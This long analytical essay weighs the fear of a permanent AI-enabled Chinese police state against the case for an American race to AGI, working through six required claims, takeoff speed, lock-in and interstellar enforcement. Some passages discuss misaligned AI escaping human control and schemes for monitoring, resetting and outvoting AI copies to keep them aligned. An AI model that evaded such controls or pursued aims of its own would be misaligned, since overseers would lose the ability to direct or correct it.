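# The fear of a permanent Chinese AI police state, and the race to build advanced AI first

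## The fear and the six claims it depends on

Much of the American debate over artificial intelligence (AI) centers on a fear about China. On this view, the first country to build a powerful enough AI will be able to dominate all the others. If that country is China, the Chinese Communist Party will use the AI to set up a police state that nobody can ever overthrow. People who hold this view usually conclude that the United States should build such an AI first and tolerate few delays.

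In its strongest form, the fear is that an AI police state would last for the whole future. Every dictatorship so far has depended on soldiers willing to shoot, neighbours willing to inform, and someone to succeed the ruler when he died. Revolts, coups, lost wars and old age have ended regimes that looked solid. A government with obedient AI could do without most of these people. Machines could watch each citizen, do the policing, fight the wars and run the economy, and they would not grow old or change sides. No foreign power would be strong enough to intervene. If humanity then spread to other star systems, the regime would spread with it, leaving no outside society that could bring change. Someone who takes this seriously may think even a modest chance of it outweighs most ordinary political concerns.

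### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the phrase may mean much less in an official statement. Transformative AI, a looser term, means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

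Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047. The expected date has moved closer quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it is already here.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes days or months and slow if it takes years or decades. People who expect a fast takeoff usually point to a feedback loop called the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. The speed matters because a country six months behind its rival would have slightly worse AI in a slow takeoff,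 but might have nothing comparable in a fast one.

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers can align an AI to orders, so that it obeys some person or office, or to values, so that it acts on principles of its own. Calling an AI aligned does not imply that its goals are good. An AI that carries out every instruction of the Chinese Politburo, as its makers intended, is perfectly aligned, and it is the kind of AI people fear. Loss of control means that no human group can direct or stop an advanced AI, whichever country built it.

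### Where the argument comes from

In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined the AI company Anthropic, set out the underlying choice between two views of what to want in the years around the arrival of a technology that automates scientific research. In his "competition" frame, the main concern is who gets the technology first, and in particular whether authoritarian governments do. His "caution" frame holds that the worst outcomes come from building it too fast or too carelessly, which makes the main concern whether anybody will be in charge of it at all.

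Karnofsky also ranked the outcomes. He placed misaligned AI, expanding through space in pursuit of its own objectives, at the bottom. The second worst outcome, which includes the permanent police state, was a scramble between rival powers that all have mature technology. He wrote that a totalitarian regime could use minds that run as software and copy themselves to entrench itself across substantial parts of the galaxy. He ranked a negotiated settlement between countries above both, and a long period of shared reflection before anyone did anything irreversible as the best outcome. In a footnote, he allowed that the bottom two could change places if power went to people who deliberately inflict suffering. Karnofsky treats endless tyranny as a reason for caution because the scramble produces it, while others cite the same danger as a reason for speed.

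He expected the competition frame to be more popular, for reasons he considered bad: beating the bad guys is more stirring than averting an accident, people are overconfident about who the good guys are, and speeding up one's own country's AI is lucrative and exciting. Still, he took both frames seriously. Much depends on how hard alignment is, and he reported disagreement about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some respondents put the chance that alignment problems would drastically damage the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%.

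In August 2022 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, presented the competition frame in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*. He asked why people who think AI might end the world do not campaign against AI companies as environmentalists campaign against oil companies. Part of his answer was that shame would mostly slow OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, whose staff took the danger seriously, and so give the lead to companies such as Facebook that cared less. Regulation could slow Facebook too, but American regulation does not bind China. Alexander asked whether we would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace summarizes the worry as a slowdown that would fall mainly on the United States while people elsewhere went fast.

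The dates are made up, as Alexander says of the first two, but they matter to the argument because each later date leaves more time for alignment research. He acknowledges that a gap of thirty years instead of four might change the answer. He also thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but when AI policy people asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded their point.

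The fullest statement of the fear is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argues that superintelligence would provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had technology twenty or thirty years ahead of Iraq's and destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops, and he puts Iraqi deaths at 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that in a fast takeoff a few months might be enough. In his view, nuclear weapons would not protect the country that fell behind, because better sensors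 would find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage its arsenal, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

The next claim is that China could take the lead. Aschenbrenner rated China's 2024 models as second-tier at best. But he thought China could make adequate chips, build power stations faster than the United States, and steal the key algorithms or the trained models from poorly guarded American laboratories.

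Aschenbrenner then moves from conquest abroad to control at home. A dictator with superintelligence could have millions of robots police the population while AI systems assessed every individual for dissent and used near-perfect lie detection to catch the disloyal. Developers could program the robot army and police to obey one man, which would end the risk of the coups and popular rebellions that have brought dictators down. With nearly all such threats gone, the ruler could lock in his power, making it practically impossible to reverse. As evidence of what the Communist Party would do with this technology, Aschenbrenner lists what it has done with less powerful tools: a million Uyghurs in camps, the crushing of a free Hong Kong, phone tracking and DNA databases, and police summonses for families whose children protest overseas.

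The final step his policy rests on is that a longer lead would give the United States more time to be careful. With a lead of two months, it would have to rush through its own takeoff with no margin for safety. With two years, it could stop for six months to fix a problem. Once it had clearly won, it could offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation. Karnofsky had mentioned this mixed position in 2021, in which one country hurries now to gain a lead large enough to let it be careful later.

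Aschenbrenner is less sure about China than his title suggests. He says he does not know the Party's intentions and that it might behave responsibly. His case does not rest on American values being better. He does not know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that can correct their mistakes. Robot police and a perfectly obedient army would also serve an American president, and Aschenbrenner grants that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He hopes the constitutional tradition would hold in that case, but this hope is much less developed than his account of what the technology can do.

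### How companies and officials took it up

By then, people in Washington had been talking about an AI race for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates this language to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly in the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

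Both parties adopted the theme. During the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, the Democrat Chris Coons worried that China was insisting on AI that reinforces the Communist Party's core values (Leach, *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, 2026). At a hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China" (*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025). In 2024, a commission that advises Congress had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. By September 2026, President Trump was proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

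People who talk about "the race" do not all mean the same thing. Small Wars Journal (2026) published a version close to Coons's, in which the United States must win with AI built on democratic values because Chinese AI would export authoritarian values. But David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. They mean a contest for market share, which a country can lose and win back, so an official who uses "the race" in this sense may not be concerned about a permanent police state.

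Critics say that talk of an AI race with China is dangerous and that many of the people promoting it gain from it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that the rhetoric itself could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh has since called the story of a US-China race for dominance largely a fiction. He adds that many of its promoters profit from it through investments and looser rules. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes much the same charge. Transformer gives examples. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its comments on the government's AI plan, and gave beating China as one reason to roll back copyright restrictions on training data. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded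 a website that told Californians a safety-testing bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Shortly after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

These commercial interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they don't refute any of them. Someone who sincerely expects superintelligence will naturally buy shares in power companies. The interests also conflict. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls export controls misguided, while Anthropic, which needs chips but doesn't sell them, wants the controls tightened.

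### The six claims

To get from the danger of a Chinese police state to the policy of an American race, one needs all of the following.

1. **One developer can pull decisively ahead.** Somebody must gain a lead in power large enough to dominate every rival (a "decisive strategic advantage"). If several countries stay roughly level, nobody gets to settle the future for everyone else.
2. **The leader can make that lead permanent.** A domination that lasts forty years and then collapses would be terrible, but history has seen such things end.
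3. **The AI will carry out the wishes or values of its maker, or of its maker's government.** If it pursues aims of its own, nobody has won, and an AI built in Shanghai is no more use to the Party than one built in San Francisco.
4. **In China's case this would mean a police state.** The Party's conduct today is evidence about what it would do with unlimited wealth and no rivals, though only indirect evidence.
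5. **That future is much worse than the one an American lead would bring.** The comparison has to be with the America that would actually hold such power.
6. **Trying to be first changes who wins, at a cost in safety worth paying.** Racing may fail, or may be unnecessary, or may spur the other side on.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives whoever controls it a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who that is, and some other actor is racing or is likely to. This case rests on national self-interest, since a state may want to avoid even mild foreign domination, whether or not its own domination would be better for the world. The fear of a permanent police state is about what would be bad for humanity, so it does require comparing domination by Beijing with domination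 by Washington. The first and last assumptions bear on the sixth claim. If AGI is far off, racing gains little, and if China is not racing, American haste may prompt it to start.

One can also accept the fear but reject the policy. Alexander seems to have come close to this position. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025), he argues that the more important AI will be, the more it matters that the free world get it first, but that safety work affects the race too little to matter. If he is right, there is no reason to skimp on safety to protect the lead.

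### Multiplying the claims

An argument that needs six claims to be true is less likely to hold than any one of them. Suppose each claim has an 80% chance of being true, which is generous for claims about a technology that nobody has built yet. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. For the whole argument to be more likely than not, each claim would need a chance of roughly 89%.

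Relying heavily on the 26% would be a mistake, partly because anyone can lower a product of probabilities by dividing the argument into more claims. A critic who split the claim about permanence into three and gave each part 80% would lower the total to 17% without any new evidence.

The bigger problem is that simply multiplying the six probabilities together assumes the claims are independent. Strictly, one should multiply the chance of the first claim by the chance of the second given that the first is true, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six are true could be anywhere from zero to 80%. It is 80% if the claims are always either all true or all false, and zero if at least one is false in every possible case.

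Some of the claims support each other. An AI strong enough to overpower every foreign army could probably hold down a population as well, so a decisive lead makes a permanent one more likely. Others conflict, and Alexander found the most important instance in a later post, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He observes that nobody "won" electricity or the car in a way that let them rule the world, and that a country two years behind in AI ordinarily just has slightly worse AI. A lead becomes decisive only if takeoff is very fast, so that a six-month Chinese lead turns overnight into nuclear fusion and starships. But then the builders have no chance to test and correct one version before the next arrives, and the AI is unlikely to do what they want. So the very fast takeoff that the first claim depends on tends to make the third claim false.

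An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely, and that a decisive lead has a 90% chance in a fast takeoff and 10% in a slow one, while an obedient AI has a 10% chance in a fast takeoff and 90% in a slow one. Each claim then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying them gives 25%, but the chance that both are true is 9%. Nobody can say how strong the real effect is. Alexander's evidence is the opinions of his acquaintances, since everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs also expects disaster. Aschenbrenner thinks a takeoff lasting months is quite plausible, but still believes that a country with a healthy lead could keep control.

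Alexander sees a similar tension between permanent control and the police state. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps out of fear of a revolt, and that a ruler nobody could revolt against would no longer have that motive.

The fear can be reasonable even if its probability is low. People insure their houses against fires far less likely than 26%, and here the entire future is at stake. But the same reasoning applies to losing control of AI, which is at least as permanent and which racing may make more likely. The two dangers can be compared by scoring a future under an American lead at 1, a future in which humans have lost control at 0, and a future under Chinese control at *v*. If racing shifts *y* percentage points of probability from Chinese to American control, and *x* points from American control to loss of control, it is worth it only if *y*(1 − *v*) is greater than *x*. With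 *y* at 5 and *x* at 3, racing helps if *v* is below 0.4 and does harm if *v* is above. Someone who thinks an eternal police state is worse than losing control to machines will put *v* below zero, and may rationally accept a larger risk of losing control to avoid it. If they instead expect that most people would live tolerably well under a rich and unchallenged Chinese government, they will put *v* much closer to 1 and should accept hardly any such risk.

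## Whether the first developer would gain lasting control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage when its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A large lead is often not enough for that. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but failed to impose the governments it wanted. The inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have Stone Age tools but have driven off most outsiders who tried to make contact.

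These examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The United States could have destroyed Hanoi or Kabul, but it was unwilling to sacrifice the lives of its own soldiers and of other people. Nobody wants anything from North Sentinel badly enough to fight for it. Mateusz asks what it would take to win at an "acceptable moral cost", but the regime that people fear would presumably be willing to do much more harm. It could therefore dominate with a smaller lead than a more scrupulous government would need. It would still care about harm to itself, which a weaker country can inflict most reliably with nuclear weapons.

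### Four routes to domination

Most accounts start with AI that does AI research. This would give a country better AI but no new territory, though it could turn a small head start into a large one. Suppose AI makes research fifty times faster, and one country reaches that point six months before its rival. In those six months it does 25 years' worth of research. According to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, a gap of about that size decided the Gulf War. If AI makes research only three times faster, six months are worth a year and a half, and the rival's weapons are only slightly older. Both figures overstate the leader's advantage, because a new weapon is no use until factories have made enough of them.

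Bostrom thought the leading project would probably gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress sped up only moderately, according to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog summary of his book. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) made a similar case from historical examples in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but later added a note that his original argument had "made a big mistake". The size of the project also matters. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. A government that starts with a quarter of the world economy would need a much smaller increase in productivity to gain a decisive advantage.

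The rival would still have a working nuclear arsenal while the leader's AI was improving, and could threaten or attack the leader's data centres. Mateusz warns that if China believed the United States was on the verge of a decisive advantage, it might strike first. The leader would be safest if nobody knew how far it had got, but progress is hard to keep secret when the project needs enormous buildings and power stations.

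A cyberattack might need a much shorter lead, since software works as soon as somebody sends it. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, mentions the possibility that a superintelligence could cripple the enemy's command and control. The attacker only has to be better than the defenders on the day of the attack. But the effect wears off as engineers repair their systems, so the attacker has to follow it with something more lasting. The attack also has to reach every weapon that matters. A submarine can still fire its missiles if its crew has orders for what to do when they lose contact with home. An attack on command systems may also look to the victim like the start of a nuclear war.

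Making the rival's nuclear weapons useless would take a much longer lead. The sensors, drones and interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagines would take decades to develop at the ordinary pace of research, and factories would then have to produce them in huge numbers. They would also have to work almost perfectly the first time, because the leader could never test them against a real attack. Suppose the rival can launch 300 warheads, and the defence has a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. On average three get through, and the chance that none does is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To have a 90% chance of stopping them all, the defence would need to stop each warhead with a probability of about 99.97%, though a ruler willing to lose a few cities could accept a less reliable defence. Meanwhile the rival could build more warheads, hide them better, or fire before the defence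 was ready.

The last route is industrial growth, which Tom Davidson examines in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If two economies grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. After AGI, though, a country could spend its output on AI workers and robots that would produce more output, so a larger economy might also grow faster. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is an economy's starting size and k sets the pace.

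Suppose two trading blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output. Under the formula, the larger bloc's output reaches infinity on a certain date. No real economy can do that, but the results before that date are still informative. The larger bloc has 86% of world output 90% of the way to that date, and 98% of world output 99% of the way there.

On this route, the leader needs more than half of world output, since otherwise everyone else could trade together and outgrow it. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson estimates that Britain's output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's during the industrial revolution. A similar gain would raise the American share to a little over 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

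Davidson is most convinced by the objection that followers can copy the leader. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model on American training methods, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of its performance. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign customers such as German factories, so many of the new robots would end up in Germany. To stay ahead, the American government would have to forbid a great deal of profitable trade. Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort of this kind. Those most likely to make that effort are a bloc of allies that extends today's export controls or a small group that has seized power.

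A reply posted under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that ideas leak at the speed of human conversation and spying, so leaks would not speed up to match a leader progressing at a hundred times the normal pace. That seems right for know-how that people carry in their heads, but a thief can copy a finished AI model just as quickly whether it contains one year of research or fifty.

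Davidson sets aside the possibility of war. A poor country with nuclear weapons can still be very hard to conquer, as North Korea is. A rival that saw itself falling behind could threaten war while it was still strong, although it would be risking its own destruction over a peaceful change in the balance of trade. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes a similar process, in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until followers can hardly catch up. In both accounts, the leader dominates the world's markets. To run a police state on the loser's territory, it would also need an army it could send in despite the loser's nuclear missiles.

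Space might change this, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that took most of the solar system would have resources no rival on Earth could match. Davidson doesn't know whether a country with 60% of the world economy could take 90% of the solar system, or only about 60%.

### Electricity, stealth bombers and the atomic bomb

Alexander's comparisons in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* suggest that none of these routes would be decisive at an ordinary pace of progress. Nobody came to rule the world by being first with electricity or the car. When the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only a little easier to see on radar. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had one or was left with ordinary bombs. Alexander thinks AI will resemble the stealth bomber unless it begins to improve itself almost without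 limit. He doubts that it will, because a shortage of computing power often holds back AI research.

The Industrial Revolution is a better comparison than electricity, and it supports the opposing side. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) likens AI to that period, when industrialising countries pulled away from everyone else. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of Britain, whose income per head was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Alexander's examples are single inventions that spread among countries that had already industrialised. Countries without industry did much worse, and many became colonies.

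However, that gap took generations to open, and it opened between countries that had industry and countries that had almost none. Among the industrial powers, Britain lost its lead. The United States and China both have advanced AI. Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that Chinese laboratories usually trail American ones by only months, and he therefore considers lasting dominance by either country unlikely. A few months' lead could have the effect that decades of industrial superiority had in the nineteenth century only if AI progress became extraordinarily fast.

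This brings back Alexander's dilemma, that a takeoff fast enough to make the lead decisive leaves no time to make the AI obedient. His overnight takeoff is an extreme case. Reports from 2026 describe a slower pace, though still faster than the spread of electricity. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. In *Research acceleration*, published the same month, OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the news site Help Net Security, people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

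If AI research were already in a runaway acceleration, the best models should be improving faster and faster. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single index, found in September 2026 that the top score had risen fairly steadily since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. This is some evidence against a runaway acceleration so far. It is weaker evidence about next year, because research that AI did in August will only show up in later models.

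The figures allow for a takeoff lasting a year or two, which would make the dilemma less severe but not resolve it. In the earlier example, where AI makes research fifty times faster, a year's worth of progress takes about a week, too little time for people to test a new generation of AI properly. They would have to let other AI systems do most of the testing, at the same speed, and would need good reason to trust those systems. A developer could therefore have both a decisive lead and an obedient AI if automated safety research keeps up with other automated research, but nobody has shown that it will.

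### What the winner does next

The independent writer Gwern Branwen also questions what the United States would do with a lead in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*. He imagines that it gets AGI a year or two before China. Now that AGI is known to be possible, Xi Jinping declares a national emergency and orders a Chinese programme. The United States has millions of AGIs and perhaps a year in which to use them. It could hack the Chinese programme as hard as possible short of nuclear war, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could also offer China a share of the technology to stop, or simply enjoy growth above 10% until the Chinese AGIs arrive. Branwen suspects that governments would choose whatever was easiest at the time. He does not accept "ask the AGIs" as a plan, because better advice would not help a government that had already ruled out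 every option that would work.

Branwen draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb Moscow at once, which might in theory have preserved the American monopoly on atomic bombs, but that was never going to happen. Whether bombing would have worked is also doubtful. In Grace's reading group, one commenter thought the United States could have conquered the world with the few bombs it had in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. The atomic bomb is Alexander's best case of a race that somebody really won, but the monopoly lasted only four years, as Drexel notes, and the United States did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union.

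Some advocates of racing propose that the winner bargain with other countries. Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a settlement from a position of strength. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a coalition of democracies to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Under either plan the winner would stop short of complete domination, so the Communist Party might well stay in power and eventually have its own AGI.

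A year's lead might not give China lasting control either. Its government might be more willing than an American one to use sabotage or force to hold back its rival, which is the best reason to think a Chinese lead would be more dangerous. But China would still face a nuclear-armed United States whose own AI was only a year behind. Anyone who thinks the United States could not dominate China with a year's lead needs a specific reason to think China could succeed with the same lead.

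### What has ended dictatorships

*The totalitarian threat*, a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan (2008), considers whether a government that came to dominate the world could last. He asks whether the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived by nature or only by luck. In extracts published on Bet On It as *What the Future Holds*, he notes that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich fell to foreign armies after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. China's Communist Party stayed in power, so only its totalitarian rule ended.

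Caplan regards succession as a police state's main weakness. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, he argues that a stable regime attracts cautious careerists, who after two generations greatly outnumber the bloodthirsty believers. Officials also lose faith when contact with freer countries shows them that people there are richer and happier. If the regime shuts out such influences, it falls behind its rivals. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the succession problem and a world government that leaves no freer country for comparison.

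In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more. The careers charity 80,000 Hours considered this much too high in an early version of its *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, arguing that most long-lasting tyrannies would still end. In a newer version, it puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These estimates are guesses, and Caplan made his long before anyone had a system like Claude. *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability* argues that the common idea of dictatorship as a trap that countries never leave comes from novels and does not fit history.

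History may be a poor guide, though, if AI removes the causes that Caplan identified. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the fullest case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), arguing that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

Finnveden and his co-authors first consider how a regime could outlast its founder. AI systems don't age, and an institution could keep copies of them in many places, with error correction to stop the copies from degrading. It could even preserve a digital copy of the founder's mind, or an AI that had studied him closely, and consult it about situations he never foresaw. Old age may matter less than people assume, however. The paper cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if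 nobody aged, evidently because most dictators lose power in other ways.

An obedient AI also has to obey someone in particular. If it obeys whoever holds the top office, rivals can fight over the office, and the succession problem returns. Having it obey one man's recorded wishes forever removes the need for a successor, but then nobody can correct his mistakes.

Coups and revolts succeed when soldiers change sides or strikes bring the state to a halt, and neither can happen if loyal AI systems do the essential jobs. People could then threaten the state only by actively working against it, and it could watch for that. In the most extreme version, a human-level AI would watch each person full-time. In 2022, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year. For 1.4 billion people, that comes to more than $120 trillion, more than the whole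 world produced that year. If the price fell a thousandfold, the total would be about $120 billion a year. Finnveden and his co-authors think much lighter surveillance would be enough.

Foreign competition disappears only if the institution has already defeated or absorbed its rivals. Surviving rivals may still matter less, because officials who might have lost faith after a trip abroad would no longer be running anything important. New ideas and inventions have also undermined old regimes, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The paper argues that an institution already far ahead of everyone else could withstand such shocks. If the threat seemed serious enough, it could forbid philosophy or halt technological progress altogether.

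The remaining danger is that the AI systems' goals might change as they learn. The institution could regularly reset them to an earlier state, have many copies vote on hard decisions, and set some systems to watch others. *AGI and Lock-in* expresses less confidence about this step than about storing information or suppressing opponents, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. Leaving aside the possibility of meeting aliens, the paper gives better-than-even odds that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

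That is an extraordinary claim. If a regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting a thousand years, the annual risk must be about 0.07%, and for a million years, less than one in 1.4 million. No human institution has come close to that level of reliability. But the paper points out that a regime would not need it at first. It could make itself safe for a few decades and use that time to make itself safe for a few centuries.

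The paper argues that such an institution could exist but says little about whether anyone would build one. It mentions that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change. It also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that its makers have solved alignment. If they haven't, the paper says, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge instead. The argument therefore strongly supports the second claim if the first and third are true, but hardly supports it otherwise. Karnofsky relied on the same idea in 2021, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed it among the weakest parts of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

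### Control across interstellar distances

Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun, about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy, and about two and a half million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. If a colony in Andromeda rebelled, the government on Earth would not hear of it for two and a half million years, and its response would take at least as long to arrive. An empire that relied on sending reinforcements would not hold together over such distances.

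Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) starts from this problem, though its aim is to protect a free and varied future. It argues that even if every star system could defend itself, one rogue system could harm all the others. Colonists might burn up whole stars in a race to claim territory. Somebody might trigger vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction that expands at the speed of light, if physics allows it. A cruel society might cause vast suffering behind unbreakable defences. With billions of galaxies drifting apart culturally, the paper argues, some such disaster is nearly certain, and punishment from another galaxy would come far too late.

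The proposed solution is to put a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The name comes from Robert Nozick's idea of a state that only protects people from force and fraud. In each new colony, the nightwatchman would keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. It would monitor heavy industry and the building of new AIs, prevent a short list of forbidden acts, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts between distant systems, where one party might otherwise profit from cheating for millions of years before the other found out. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else. Legitimate authorities could send the nightwatchmen updates, for example if somebody discovered a new way to destroy the universe.

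The authors admit that this would lock in whatever rules the nightwatchmen enforce. If every nightwatchman had the same design, a single flaw could ruin every colony, but using several designs would make it more likely that at least one was defective. They suggest that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. They would trust no present-day government with such a device, because it could also be used to find political dissidents. They would probably oppose the whole scheme unless engineers could guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow rules.

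A tyranny could also use the nightwatchman, which already has the abilities a tyranny would need in an enforcer. Nobody in the colony can overpower it, it watches everything important, and it copies itself into every further colony. The designer would only have to lengthen the list of forbidden acts and change who counts as a legitimate authority. Forethought's guarantee would protect people if many parties inspected the design before launch and agreed on the rules, but not if one government controlled the launches, since that government could ask its engineers to guarantee obedience to a different list.

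A tyrant's list would be harder to enforce precisely, because disloyalty may leave no physical trace, unlike building a starship, which takes a large factory. But a regime that did not mind punishing innocent people could use a crude test. It could also avoid most of the difficulty by sending only loyal machines into space, or by settling only a few neighbouring stars, which messages would reach within years. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that settling those stars would be enough to survive the death of the sun.

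The ruler would have no real control over the distant colonies. His orders to Andromeda would arrive millions of years out of date, so in practice the colonies would follow the rules sent with the probe. He could allow later updates from Earth, but then anyone who overthrew his government could order the colonies freed. If he forbade updates, revolutionaries at home could not free the colonies, but nobody on Earth could correct a fault in the enforcer either.

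## Whether an AI takes on the values of the country that made it

The nightwatchman would enforce whatever rules its designer gave it. The third claim is that advanced AI will be just as faithful to the company that builds it, or to that company's government.

A developer's nationality could affect its AI in three ways. Training data and methods shape the values the AI states, laws and censors shape what it refuses to write or do, and the chain of command determines whom it obeys. An AI's stated values may not match what it refuses or whom it obeys, just as a civil servant may hold liberal opinions, avoid forbidden subjects and still carry out every order of a government he dislikes. Researchers have studied stated values and refusals closely because anyone can question a chatbot. They know much less about whom an AI would obey, although the fear of a permanent police state depends mostly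 on that.

### Answers to value surveys

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires to ten Chinese and ten American models. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each of 36 statements describes them. The statements cover care, equality, reward according to merit, loyalty, authority and purity, and one is about teaching children to be loyal to their country. The other questionnaire used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether things such as divorce, euthanasia and the death penalty are ever justifiable, on a scale from 1 to 10.

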